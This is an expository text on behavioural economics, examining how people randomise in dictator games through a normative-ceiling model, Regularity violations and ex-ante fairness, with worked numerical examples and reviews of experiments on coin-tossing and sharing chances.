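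Adding a more generous option can raise the standard even if the person choosing hardly ever picks it. For example, a charity might add a very large suggested amount to its donation page. Few donors choose it, but in the model it can increase the share who pick the middle amount and reduce the share who pick the smallest. Adding an amount below the existing maximum couldn't have this effect.

### How the ceiling enters the cost

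From a menu A, the dictator picks the probabilities p(x) that maximise

the sum over all x in A of [u(x1)p(x) − c(p(x), t)],

where u depends only on her own payoff and t is the ceiling, the highest norm value φ(y) of any y in A.

Dillenberger and Sadowski's shame model uses the same maximum. In the simplest version of that model, a higher maximum makes every option worse by the same amount, so it can't affect what the dictator picks. Here it can affect her choice, because it makes the marginal cost rise faster as she puts more probability on one option. She therefore spreads her choices more evenly and responds less to money.

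People may find it harder to always keep everything when a fair option is available. Lin and Reich provide some independent evidence that people avoid committing to keep everything. In *To Give or Not to Give?*, they found that some people preferred to let chance decide whether or how much they gave.

In the main worked example, u(x1) = x1 and φ(x) = x2, so the norm value of an allocation is simply what the recipient gets. The cost is

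c(p,t) = γ(t)[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], with γ(t) = e^(t/5).

The number γ works like a temperature, and the hotter the menu, the less her choices depend on money. At the best mixture, own payoff minus marginal cost is the same number, λ, for every allocation, so

x1 − λ = γ ln(p/(1 − p)).

Solving for p gives

p = 1/(1 + exp((λ − x1)/γ)),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. This resembles the logit model, except that here payoffs act on each option's odds, p/(1 − p), rather than on the ratio between two options' probabilities.

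### Adding (0,10)

On the menu {(5,5),(10,0)}, the most the recipient can get is 5, so the temperature is e, or 2.72. With only two options, λ is halfway between the dictator's payoffs, at 7.5. For (10,0), (10 − 7.5)/2.72 is 0.92, so the dictator picks (10,0) with probability 71.5% and (5,5) with probability 28.5%.

Adding (0,10) raises the ceiling to 10 and the temperature to e², or 7.39. Now λ must solve

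1/(1 + exp((λ − 10)/7.39)) + 1/(1 + exp((λ − 5)/7.39)) + 1/(1 + exp(λ/7.39)) = 1.

The solution is λ = 10.50, and the three terms are 48.3%, 32.2% and 19.5%. The table adds the other two pairs.

| Menu | Temperature | (0,10) | (5,5) | (10,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {(5,5),(10,0)} | 2.72 | – | 28.5% | 71.5% |
| {(0,10),(10,0)} | 7.39 | 33.7% | – | 66.3% |
| {(0,10),(5,5)} | 7.39 | 41.6% | 58.4% | – |
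| {(0,10),(5,5),(10,0)} | 7.39 | 19.5% | 32.2% | 48.3% |

The probability of the equal split rises from 28.5% to 32.2%, which violates Regularity. The new option takes probability from both old ones, but it also makes her choice probabilities more even, and for (5,5) the second effect outweighs the first. If the temperature had stayed at 2.72, the probability of (5,5) would have fallen to 25.9%.

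The other two pairs already contain (0,10), so adding the missing allocation leaves the temperature at 7.39 and reduces the probability of both existing options. This happens whether the experimenter adds (5,5) to {(0,10),(10,0)} or (10,0) to {(0,10),(5,5)}.

### Which options can gain?

Hashidate and Yoshihara prove a general version of this result. Suppose an added option raises the ceiling from t to t′ and changes λ to λ′. An old option with probability p becomes more likely exactly when

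c′(p,t′) − c′(p,t) < λ − λ′,

where c′ is the marginal cost. The left side is what the higher ceiling adds to the marginal cost at the option's original probability. The right side is the same for every option.

The left side increases with p because a higher ceiling makes the marginal cost rise faster. Only options whose original probability was below some cut-off can therefore gain. In the example the cut-off is 34.5%, so (5,5), which started at 28.5%, becomes more likely, and (10,0), which started at 71.5%, becomes less likely.

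In this model she is always more likely to pick options that pay her more, so the options below the cut-off are the least selfish ones. The new option must get some probability, so at least one old option loses some. The most selfish option always becomes less likely, because it had the highest probability before the new option was added.

If the ceiling doesn't rise, the cost function stays the same and the left side is zero for every option. The choice probabilities of the old options must then all move in the same direction, and since at least one falls, they all fall. So a violation of Regularity requires a higher ceiling.

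This prediction holds for any cost function that becomes more curved as the ceiling rises. It therefore improves on the test with {(4,4),(5,2)} and (6,1), where changing the cost function reversed the result.

But a higher ceiling doesn't guarantee a violation. Suppose that adding (0,10) raised the temperature only from 2.72 to 3. The probability of (5,5) would then fall from 28.5% to 27.1%, because the choice probabilities wouldn't even out enough to offset the share that goes to the new option. The temperature has to pass about 3.45 before (5,5) gains. With this cost function, someone who picks (5,5) from the pair more than a third of the time can never pick it more often after (0,10) is added, however high the temperature rises.

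The model can therefore describe people who violate Regularity and people who don't. Both groups were large in Filiz-Ozbay, Ozbay and Vu's experiment, the source of these menus.

### A norm of equality

The norm could instead favour equality, so that the dictator considers an allocation better the smaller its payoff gap. The equal split then sets the standard whenever it is available, while (0,10) and (10,0) are equally bad. To keep the comparison simple, let the temperature be 7.39 when (5,5) is on the menu and 2.72 when it isn't.

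| Menu | Temperature | (0,10) | (5,5) | (10,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {(0,10),(10,0)} | 2.72 | 13.7% | – | 86.3% |
| {(5,5),(10,0)} | 7.39 | – | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| {(0,10),(5,5)} | 7.39 | 41.6% | 58.4% | – |
| {(0,10),(5,5),(10,0)} | 7.39 | 19.5% | 32.2% | 48.3% |

When the most generous option on the menu sets the standard, only adding (5,5) raises that standard. Adding it to {(0,10),(10,0)} raises the probability of (0,10) from 13.7% to 19.5% and lowers that of (10,0) from 86.3% to 48.3%. Adding (0,10) to {(5,5),(10,0)}, which caused the violation under the generous norm, now lowers the probability of (5,5) from 41.6% to 32.2%.

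When an equal split becomes available, this dictator is more likely to give everything away. That is an odd effect for a norm of equality, since (0,10) is as unequal as (10,0). It happens because the ceiling raises the penalty for every kind of commitment, and at a given probability, choosing (5,5) carries exactly the same penalty as choosing (10,0).

This also shows how an inequity-averse norm differs from an inequity-averse taste. A Fehr-Schmidt dictator with b above 1/2 prefers (5,5) to (10,0) and picks it. With an inequity-averse norm, she still prefers (10,0), because only her own payoff enters her utility, but the equal split makes her less likely to take it. A taste for equality would also apply to a menu with one allocation, while the norm would have no effect there because she has no probabilities to choose.

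Hashidate and Yoshihara list what can happen on the four menus under each possible norm.

| Allocation with the highest norm value | Addition that can violate Regularity | Only allocation that can become more likely |
|---|---|---|
| (0,10) | (0,10) to {(5,5),(10,0)} | (5,5) |
| (5,5) | (5,5) to {(0,10),(10,0)} | (0,10) |
| (10,0) | (10,0) to {(0,10),(5,5)} | (0,10) |

The last row describes someone who thinks keeping the money is right. With the same two temperatures, adding (10,0) lowers the probability of (0,10) from 28.5% to 19.5%, so she doesn't violate Regularity even though the ceiling has risen. She would violate it only if the temperature went above about 22.6. It is also hard to see why committing should be more difficult for her once the option she approves of is available. Interpreting the cost as social pressure works much better for the other two norms.

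A violation tells the experimenter which allocation the person ranks highest, without any need to estimate the cost function. If she never violates Regularity, the experimenter learns nothing about her norm. Three kinds of result would contradict the model:

- (10,0) becomes more likely after any addition.
- (5,5) becomes more likely when the experimenter adds (10,0).
- The same person violates Regularity after two different additions.

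If the experimenter estimates probabilities from only a few choices, any of these could also appear by chance. Filiz-Ozbay and colleagues avoided this problem by having dictators state the probabilities directly.

### Recovering the rest of the norm

With the four menus, an experimenter can identify only the best of three allocations. To rank any two allocations, x and y, the experimenter could add x to one copy of a menu and y to another, and see which addition discourages selfish choices more. But an option can make the others less likely to be chosen simply because it pays the dictator well.

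Under the generous norm, adding (0,10) to {(5,5),(10,0)} reduces the probability of choosing (10,0) to 48.3%, whereas adding (5,0) reduces it only to about 61%. The ranking reverses if the menu already has an option more generous than either. Neither addition can then raise the standard, and (5,0) draws more probability from the other options because it pays the decision-maker $5 rather than nothing.

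Hashidate and Yoshihara deal with this by calibrating the comparison. They look for cases where some option on the original menu, w, is equally likely to be chosen whether x or y is added. Then they check an option that is more selfish than w. If that option is never more likely to be chosen with x added than with y added, x is at least as good as y by her norm.

For example, adding either (7.6,10) or (0,5) to {(5,5),(10,0)} gives (5,5) a probability of about 25.9%. The probability of (10,0) is 68.8% when the added option is (0,5) but only 40.8% when it is (7.6,10). Since (5,5) is equally likely in both menus, the difference in the probability of (10,0) comes from the ceiling, and (7.6,10) must have the higher norm value.

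Calibration fixes the 2023 definition, under which (4,4) and (6,1) could each be normatively better than the other. But it is hard to apply in an experiment, because the definition covers every possible menu and finding two menus that give w exactly the same probability would take many trials. Researchers would probably have to test a few norms chosen in advance.

Of the model's seven axioms, two are the most important. The first, Normative Independence, requires that, for each ceiling, probabilities can be rescaled so that the difference between two options is the same on every menu that contains them both. In the example, the rescaled probability is the temperature times the logarithm of the odds. On the menu with only (10,0) and (5,5), the logarithms are 0.92 and −0.92 and the temperature is 2.72, so the rescaled probabilities differ by 5. On the three-option menu, the logarithms are −0.07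 and −0.74 and the temperature is 7.39, so the difference is again 5, the amount of money she gains by picking (10,0) instead of (5,5).

If the same rescaling worked at every ceiling, the cost would not depend on the menu and nobody could violate Regularity. Normative Independence allows the rescaling to differ between ceilings, but not between menus with the same ceiling. The menu-dependent version of Fudenberg and colleagues' model has no such restriction.

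The other new axiom, Normative Selectivity, requires that money have less effect on choices when the ceiling is higher. Suppose a dictator picks an option half the time, and the experimenter raises its payoff by $1 while adjusting another option to keep λ the same. The probability of choosing the first option rises to 59.1% at a temperature of 2.72, but only to 53.4% at 7.39. The axiom rules out a larger increase under the higher ceiling.

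The remaining axioms require, among other things, that every option have some chance of being chosen and that options with higher payoffs be chosen more often. Hashidate and Yoshihara prove that the model can represent choices if and only if those choices satisfy all seven axioms.

Even perfect data on choice probabilities would not show how much better one allocation is than another by the dictator's norm, because only the order of the norm values affects her choices. Nor would they show how unpleasant she finds a high ceiling. If every menu with (0,10) in it made her worse off by the equivalent of another $3, her choice probabilities would stay the same, but she would pay up to $3 more to avoid those menus. The model therefore does not predict who would take $9 to leave a $10 dictator game, the behaviour that theories of shame were meant to explain.

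### Who doesn't fit?

In this model, the most selfish option is always the most likely choice, whatever the norm and however high the ceiling, so the model cannot describe someone who usually picks (5,5) over (10,0). Hashidate and Yoshihara acknowledge this as a limit on its scope. They report that dictators in the giving experiment overwhelmingly chose the higher payoff for themselves from {(0,10),(10,0)} and {(0,10),(5,5)}, but these are easy cases because the alternative was to take nothing. They consider {(5,5),(10,0)} borderline and the best test of the restriction.

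Other experiments suggest that many people don't favour the selfish option. In the early version of the dictator game that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1986, most participants chose $10 for each person over $18 for themselves and $2 for the other. In the moral wiggle room experiment, 74% of fully informed dictators chose (5,5) over (6,1). Each person chose only once, so these results can't show how often any individual would share. But a large majority for sharing would have been very unlikely if every participant had favoured the selfish option.

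The obvious fix is to let u depend on the recipient's payoff as well. Hashidate and Yoshihara resist this because their calibrated comparison requires knowing which of two options the dictator prefers apart from the norm. With selfish utility, she prefers the one that pays her more. With a general utility, they would have to infer both her tastes and her norm from the same choices, and they don't yet know how to separate the two.

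The repair would also change the model's main prediction. Suppose a dictator values (5,5) at 10, (10,0) at 5 and (0,10) at 0. The calculation is the same as before with two labels swapped, so adding (0,10) raises the probability of (10,0) from 28.5% to 32.2%. The options that gain probability are the ones she seldom picks, which for a habitual sharer means the selfish one. An experiment in which (10,0) became more likely would refute the published model, but not the idea that the best option on the menu makes people less decisive.

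A more basic problem is that she doesn't care what the recipient gets when her own payoff is fixed. The cost depends on the menu and not on the option she chooses, so she is equally likely to choose either of two options that pay her the same. From {(5,0),(5,10)}, she would leave the recipient with nothing half the time, although giving him 10 is free. In Charness and Rabin's experiments, 69% of choosers took (400,750) over (400,400), whereas the model predicts about half.

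The norm can even make her waste money. In the worked example, {(0,0),(10,10)} has a ceiling of 10, so she picks (0,0) 33.7% of the time. Hardly any of Miao and Zhong's participants randomised on this menu. The shame example in the 2023 draft had almost the same flaw. A milder norm would make (0,0) rarer but could never eliminate it, since the model gives every option some probability. In the giving experiment, 44.2% of dictators gave some probability to all three allocations when they could, so the assumption fits many of them, but not most.

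### The standard or the fear of getting nothing?

Filiz-Ozbay and colleagues suggest another reason people might randomise differently on these menus. Any mixture of (5,5) and (10,0) guarantees the dictator at least $5. Once (0,10) is available, a mixture that includes it might leave her with nothing. If she dislikes that risk, her reluctance to randomise could depend on the worst payoff she might get rather than on the most she could give the recipient.

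Under the generous norm, the four menus can't separate these explanations. The ceiling is high on exactly the three menus where her worst payoff is zero, so both explanations would give the same probabilities, with a temperature of 7.39 on those menus and 2.72 on the other. The explanations are easier to separate under the inequity-averse norm. Adding (5,5) to {(0,10),(10,0)} raises that norm's ceiling but leaves her worst payoff at zero, so if (0,10) became more likely, the risk of getting nothing could not explain it.

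For the generous norm, Hashidate and Yoshihara propose starting with the menu {(5,0),(8,2)} and adding (5,10). This raises the recipient's best payoff from $2 to $10, while every option still gives the dictator at least $5. In the worked example, the temperature rises from 1.49 to 7.39.

| Menu and explanation | (5,0) | (8,2) | (5,10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {(5,0),(8,2)} | 26.8% | 73.2% | – |
| (5,10) added, ceiling matters | 30.3% | 39.5% | 30.3% |
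| (5,10) added, only her worst payoff matters | 18.5% | 63.0% | 18.5% |

If the ceiling matters, (5,0) can become more likely. If only her worst payoff matters, the cost doesn't change and Regularity holds.

However, (5,0) is worse for both people than (8,2). A dictator who picks it more often after seeing (5,10) gives up $3 to hurt the recipient, which is hard to describe as a response to a norm of generosity. Participants will probably almost never choose (5,0) from either menu. That would make the experiment uninformative, though it wouldn't refute the ceiling model, which allows a violation without requiring one.

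A better test might be to add (5,10) to {(5,5),(12,0)}. Her worst payoff is again $5 with or without the new option, but this time people do choose the less selfish of the original options. With the same cost function, the probability of (5,5) rises from 21.6% to 26.1% if the ceiling matters and falls to 15.0% if only her worst payoff matters. For someone whose norm favours equality, (5,5) already sets the ceiling, so adding (5,10) should make (5,5) less likely under either explanation.

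## Do people randomise to be fair, or to avoid committing to a selfish choice?

A dictator who sets a 70% chance of (10,0) and a 30% chance of (5,5) may do so because she finds it hard to commit to keeping everything, which is the explanation in the normative-ceiling model. She may instead want to give the recipient a reasonable chance of getting something. Economists call this second motive ex-ante fairness. A person with this motive wants expected payoffs to be equal, even if the draw will leave one person with more.

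### A fair chance of an unequal result

Mark Machina described the standard example in 1989. A mother has one treat that she can't divide and two children whom she loves equally. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one.

Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher (2013), in *On the Difference between Social and Private Goods*, asked 56 people to imagine being this mother with one piece of candy, and about 95% chose the coin. Another 101 people learned that the candy was green and that only one of the children liked green candy best, and 67% of them still chose the coin.

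In most economic theories, a lottery can't be better than its best possible result. Suppose a mother tosses a coin to decide which of two children gets a candy. Whichever child wins, she could have given that child the candy without tossing. If she is indifferent between the children, the toss should be just as good as picking one. If she prefers to give the candy to one of them, the toss should be worse than giving it to that child directly.

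To explain the coin, a theory has to value the lottery itself. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proposed a formula that does this, and Kota Saito derived it from axioms in 2013. Feldman and López Vargas (2023), in *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, treat it as the leading model of both kinds of fairness. If U is Fehr-Schmidt utility and E stands for an expected value, a lottery is worth

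δU(E[x1], E[x2]) + (1 − δ)E[U(x1, x2)].

The first part applies inequality aversion to the expected payoffs. The second applies it to each possible result and takes the average. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on ex-ante fairness.

Suppose a dictator can choose any mixture of (10,0) and (0,10), and that *a*, her dislike of being behind, and *b*, her dislike of being ahead, are both 0.8. Taking (10,0) for certain is worth 10 − 8 = 2 to her, and (0,10) is worth −8. A fair coin gives each person an expected payoff of 5, so the first part of the formula is worth 5. The second part is the average of 2 and −8, which is −3. If δ is 0.75, the first part has a weight of 0.75 and the second 0.25, so the toss is worth 3.75 − 0.75 = 3 and she prefers it to keeping the money.

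More generally, let p be the probability of (10,0), and suppose it is at least 1/2. In expectation she is ahead by 20p − 10, so the two parts of the formula are

10p − b(20p − 10) for the expected payoffs,

p(10 − 10b) − (1 − p)10a for the results.

As p rises, the first part changes at a rate of 10(1 − 2b) and the second at a rate of 10(1 + a − b). She prefers to lower p to 1/2 when the loss in the first part outweighs the gain in the second, which happens when

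δ > (1 + a − b)/(a + b).

She never gives herself less than a 1/2 chance of the whole sum, because she would then be behind in expectation and both parts would fall. For her to toss a coin, δ has to exceed 0.625 if *a* and *b* are both 0.8, and 0.83 if both are 0.6. If *b* is below 1/2, no value of δ is high enough. So only people who would share the sum equally if they could are willing to toss a coin for it.

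### Giving away chances

Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, gave dictators a choice like the mother's, except that each dictator was also one of the two possible recipients. The 76 dictators, students at the University of Maryland, each divided 100 tokens between themselves and another person in each of six tasks, one of which counted for payment. In the ordinary task, a token was worth 10 cents to whoever held it. In another task, each token gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a $10 prize that only one of the two people could get.

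| | Dividing money | Dividing chances |
|---|---|---|
| Average given, out of 100 tokens | 21.1 | 18.0 |
| Gave nothing | 50% | 57% |
| Gave exactly half | 22% | 16% |

A dictator who cares only about equal results has no reason to give the recipient a chance of winning, because one person will end up with $10 and the other with nothing whatever she does. Yet 43% of dictators gave the recipient some chance, and the difference between the two tasks was not statistically significant.

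This is good evidence that many people care about expected payoffs, but it fits Saito's formula only partly. In the formula, a dictator either keeps all the chances or gives half, whereas about 27% of these dictators gave some other amount. A penalty that grows faster as the expected gap widens could explain the smaller gifts, for the same reason it explains gifts of $2 in the ordinary game.

In two further tasks, the dictator kept her remaining tokens as money and gave the recipient only a chance to win a prize. On average, dictators gave less than in the ordinary game, even though every token given still raised the recipient's expected payoff by 10 cents. Someone who cared only about expected payoffs would have given just as much.

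Dislike of unequal results might explain this when the prize was $10, because a lucky recipient would end up ahead of a dictator who had given anything. If that were the main reason, dictators should have given more when the prize was only $5, but those who gave anything gave less. Brock and colleagues conclude that combining the two kinds of fairness may best describe the behaviour. They also suggest that risk let dictators hide their selfishness, because a recipient who got nothing couldn't tell whether the cause was a mean dictator or bad luck.

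In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (2016), Exley found that people use risk as an excuse for selfishness. When they had to choose between money for themselves and money for a charity, they acted as if they disliked risk to the charity more, and risk to themselves less, than they otherwise did.

Other researchers have also found that people share chances. In *‘Give me a chance!’ An experiment in social decision under risk*, Krawczyk and Le Lec let dictators share chances of a prize, both when only one person could win and when the two draws were independent. According to Feldman and López Vargas, at least a third of the participants in this experiment and in the one by Brock and colleagues gave some probability to a result that was worse for themselves.

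Feldman and López Vargas argue that these experiments underestimate how common the motive is, because each offered only a few decisions. In their own experiment, each participant made 28 decisions about the probabilities of two outcomes, one better for the participant and the other better for her partner. Depending on the method, they classify 50% to 60% of participants as consistently seeking ex-ante fairness.

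The first part of Saito's formula depends only on expected payoffs, not on risk, which implies that people who put more weight on that part should tolerate more risk. Feldman and López Vargas also found no evidence that they do, which is a problem for the formula. Their own model treats ex-ante fairness as a dislike of any difference between the risks that two people face, and it doesn't tie this dislike to how much risk a person accepts.

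People cared about unequal results even when both people had equal chances. Participants also chose between safe and risky payments in two settings, one where both people won or lost together and one where one person's gain was the other's loss. Each person faced the same risk in both settings, but participants chose the safe payment over 50% more often when the risky one would leave the two people unequal.

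### Tossing a coin when an equal split is available

Giving each person a chance at a prize makes sense when nobody can divide it. Sandroni and colleagues found that people also toss coins when they could share. At a laboratory in Munich, 46 dictators chose between taking €7.50 and leaving the recipient nothing, taking €5 each, and tossing a coin between the two. In a second version, tossing the coin cost each person 10 cents, and the selfish allocation gave the recipient €0.50 so that they could afford the fee. Sixty other people could keep €1, give it to the German Red Cross or toss a coin. A final group of 48 could keep €2.50, spend it on a coffee mug or toss a coin.

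| Decision | Kept the money | Gave it up | Tossed the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with another participant | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| The same, with a costly toss | 46% | 33% | 21% |
| Give to the Red Cross | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Buy a mug | 54% | 40% | 6% |

In the costly version, a fifth of dictators still paid 10 cents to toss the coin. Indifference between the allocations doesn't explain their choice, because an indifferent dictator would not pay for a toss.

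People probably don't toss a coin whenever a decision is close, because few tossed one when deciding whether to buy a mug. Among the rest, almost as many bought the mug as declined it, so neither choice was obvious. In two other versions, with a less attractive mug or a lower price, at most 11% tossed a coin. People also took about as long to decide about the mug as about sharing, which suggests that sharing was not simply harder to think about.

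Sandroni and colleagues tested whether dictators toss coins to look better to the recipient. In the basic experiment, the recipient was a fellow participant who knew the dictator's options and learned what she chose. In another version, the recipient was the Red Cross, which knew nothing about the experiment, and nearly as many dictators tossed. Looking good to the recipient therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for tossing, although the two versions also differed in the stake and the type of recipient. People may still have wanted to look good to the experimenters or to themselves.

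Saito's formula can't explain these tosses either. In a toss between (7.50,0) and (5,5), the dictator never gets less than the recipient. Her penalty is *b* times the gap between them, and that gap is 3.75 whether she compares expected payoffs or averages the gaps in the two outcomes. The toss is worth the average of the two allocations, so it can't be better than both. When it costs 10 cents, it is worse than at least one of them.

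Fairness could explain the toss if a dictator cared only about expected payoffs and subtracted a penalty of d²/12 from her own when the expected gap was d. She would then value (7.50,0) at 2.8, (5,5) at 5, and the toss, which has expected payoffs of (6.25,2.50), at 5.1. She would use the coin to give half the gift on average, because the experimenter lets her give only all of it or none. A dictator who is reluctant to commit to the selfish choice would also toss the coin, so this experiment can't distinguish the two motives.

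Miao and Zhong gave dictators a finer choice of probabilities, in steps of 10 percentage points. Some of their menus paired an allocation such as (16,4) with (0,0). If (16,4) has probability p, the expected payoffs are 16p and 4p, and under Saito's formula the value of the mixture is p times the value of (16,4). The formula therefore predicts a probability of zero or one, but some participants chose a probability in between. Of the 157 people in the first experiment, 55% behaved as if they were purely selfish, and nobody behaved as if they only wanted to minimise inequality.

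### How well do the models fit?

In *Stochastic Choices in Giving* (2025), Filiz-Ozbay, Ozbay and Vu had 104 dictators set the probabilities of the allocations in four menus, which are also the main example for the normative-ceiling model. Hashidate and Yoshihara report that only 17% of the dictators never randomised.

Working through Saito's formula for these menus shows how little randomising it allows. Apart from exact ties, the predictions are as follows.

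| Menu | b below 1/2 | b above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| {(5,5),(10,0)} | (10,0) | (5,5) |
| {(0,10),(5,5)} | (5,5) | (5,5) |
| {(0,10),(10,0)} | (10,0) | (10,0) or an even toss |
| {(0,10),(5,5),(10,0)} | (10,0) | (5,5) |

When the equal split is available, a dictator who wants fairness can choose it and get both equal expected payoffs and equal results, so she gains nothing from a lottery. The formula fits 27% of the dictators, and a quadratic model by Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal fits 41%. The quadratic model allows a wider range of mixtures because it lets the value of a lottery depend on the squares and products of the two people's expected utilities. But it still predicts that a person will mix at most two allocations, and nearly half of the dictators mixed three.

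Menu-dependent perturbed utility, in which committing to a choice lowers a person's utility by an amount that can differ between menus, fits 82 of the 104 (78.85%). Fudenberg and colleagues put no restriction on how this amount varies, so the model predicts very little about the probabilities themselves, and its better fit doesn't mean that it explains behaviour three times as well as fairness does.

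Hashidate and Yoshihara prove that, when every option has some chance of being chosen, the model requires only that a person's choice frequencies rank the options consistently. Suppose a dictator chooses (10,0) 90% of the time and (5,5) 10% of the time when those are the only options. If the experimenter then adds (0,10), the model fits equally well whether she chooses (10,0) 98% of the time or 35% of the time, as long as she still chooses it more often than (5,5).

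Someone who set all her probabilities at random would pass the test, by ranking the options consistently on these four menus, only about one time in eight. But anyone who always gives more probability to options that pay her more will pass, whatever her reason for randomising. Saito's formula is stricter because it predicts probabilities of exactly 0%, 50% or 100%, so a dictator who sets 45% contradicts it. The gap between 27% and 79% therefore mostly reflects how much each model rules out.

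Hashidate and Yoshihara's own model is a special case of menu-dependent perturbed utility, so it can't fit more people than the general version. They don't report how many it fits. Because the model gives every option a positive probability, it could fit at most the 44.2% who used all three options.

Fits of this kind also depend on what a researcher counts as random error. Regularity, the rule that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen, is a more demanding test than consistent ranking. Someone who picked her probabilities at random, with every mixture equally likely, would satisfy it on these menus only one time in 60. It held for 58% of the dictators, so most of them were not choosing carelessly. If everyone who never randomised satisfied the rule, about half of those who did randomise violated it.

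### What adding (0,10) can reveal

Hashidate and Yoshihara (2021) found in *Stochastic Expected Inequity-Averse Choice* that ex-ante fairness can also cause violations of Regularity. The dictator from the first example, with *a* and *b* at 0.8 and δ at 0.75, values (10,0) at 2 and (2.5,2.5) at 2.5, so she always picks the equal split from that pair. When the experimenter adds (0,10), she can toss a coin between (10,0) and (0,10), which she values at 3. She therefore chooses the coin toss, and the probability of (10,0) rises from zero to 50%.

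In the normative-ceiling model, the most selfish option can never gain from an addition. Hashidate and Yoshihara use this difference to separate the motives on the menus of the giving experiment. Their example combines a concern for equal expected payoffs with a fixed cost of committing. If m is the dictator's expected payoff, she maximises

m − 0.75(m − 5)² − the cost of committing,

where the cost is the same as in the normative-ceiling example but with a constant temperature of 0.5.

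On {(5,5),(10,0)}, let q be the probability of (10,0). Then m = 5 + 5q, and the best q solves

5 − 37.5q = ln(q/(1 − q)),

which gives 17.5%. The table shows what happens when the experimenter adds (0,10).

| Menu | (0,10) | (5,5) | (10,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {(5,5),(10,0)} | – | 82.5% | 17.5% |
| {(0,10),(5,5),(10,0)} | 27.0% | 33.1% | 39.9% |

Hashidate and Yoshihara explain the rise in (10,0) by saying that a mixture of the extremes gives the same expected allocation as (5,5) while paying the dictator more. That can't be right, because an even toss between (10,0) and (0,10) pays her $5 on average, the same as the equal split. In their example, her expected payoff falls from $5.87 to $5.65. A better explanation is that she dislikes committing to (5,5), but on the shorter menu, which lacks (0,10), every move away from it makes the expected payoffs less equal. Adding (0,10) lets her spread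 her choices in both directions and keep the expected payoffs close.

If (10,0) becomes more likely in this test, the published normative-ceiling model is wrong about that person. If it doesn't, she may still care about ex-ante fairness, but not enough to make (10,0) more likely. We can see this by replacing the squared term with k times the Fehr-Schmidt value of the expected payoffs and setting *b* to 0.8.

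| Weight on fairness, k | (10,0) from {(5,5),(10,0)} | (10,0) after adding (0,10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| 1.8 | 40.1% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 33.3% |

Only the last dictator violates Regularity. The first cares about fairness, but on these two menus her choices are almost indistinguishable from those of someone who only likes money and sometimes picks something else. Hashidate and Yoshihara acknowledge that their model can match the choices of a person with a weak enough concern for fairness.

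A rise in choices of (10,0) is also inconclusive, because a higher ceiling can have the same effect on someone who usually shares. The ranking of the options could help distinguish the two explanations. A person who usually shares still chooses (5,5) more often than (10,0) after the option is added, whereas in Hashidate and Yoshihara's fairness example, (10,0) becomes the more frequent choice. Menu-dependent perturbed utility doesn't allow this reversal, so the 22 dictators it doesn't fit are worth checking for ex-ante fairness, although some of them may have answered carelessly.

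Dictators who give (0,10) zero probability on the longest menu could provide evidence of a menu effect. The lottery such a dictator chooses is also available on {(5,5),(10,0)}, so if she cares only about the lottery she creates, she should set the same probabilities on both menus. If she instead moves probability between (5,5) and (10,0), the presence of (0,10) has affected her choice, which would count against ex-ante fairness as the whole explanation. The normative-ceiling model would have to allow probabilities of zero to describe her.

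Hashidate and Yoshihara's draft of November 2026 gives only the overall violation rate, 42%. They point out that the existing data could also show which menus the violations occurred on and which allocations became more likely, but the draft doesn't report either. If most violations made (5,5) more likely after (0,10) was added, they would support a norm of generosity, or the fear of being left with nothing. If most made (10,0) more likely, they would count against the published model. The overall rate is equally compatible with either pattern.

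### Is a stated probability the same as a varying choice?

Filiz-Ozbay and colleagues asked for probabilities directly, whereas theories of stochastic choice usually concern how often a person picks each option when she faces the same menu repeatedly. Asking directly helps distinguish deliberate randomisation from changing tastes. A person whose tastes vary still has a favourite at any given moment, so she should give it 100%. Someone who sets 70% and 30% is randomising on purpose, or is at least willing to.

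But the probabilities a dictator states can also change with her mood. If she feels selfish when she sees the short menu and generous when she sees the long one, she may set (5,5) at 20% on the short menu and 40% on the long one, which would count as a violation of Regularity. If she saw each menu ten times, her average probabilities might show no violation. So some of the 42% could reflect changing moods, even though stated probabilities seem to rule out that explanation.

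Asking people for probabilities may also encourage them to mix, because those who see a box for each of three probabilities may assume that a sensible answer uses all of them. The method can greatly affect how much mixing researchers observe. Far more of Agranov and Ortoleva's students varied their answers to repeated questions than paid for a coin toss, although the toss was available on only some questions. When researchers collected one-off mixtures and repeated choices from the same people in a non-social setting, the proportions did not match.

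In a dictator game, setting probabilities may make selfishness easier as well as giving people a way to be fair. A dictator who picks (10,0) knows that she has left the recipient with nothing, but one who gives it a 90% chance can tell herself that he could have got more. A recipient who sees only the result can't tell whether she picked it or left it to chance. Researchers could measure this effect by having the same dictators set probabilities for a menu of allocations and also choose from it many times, with one decision drawn for payment. They could vary whether the recipient learns the probabilities or only the result.
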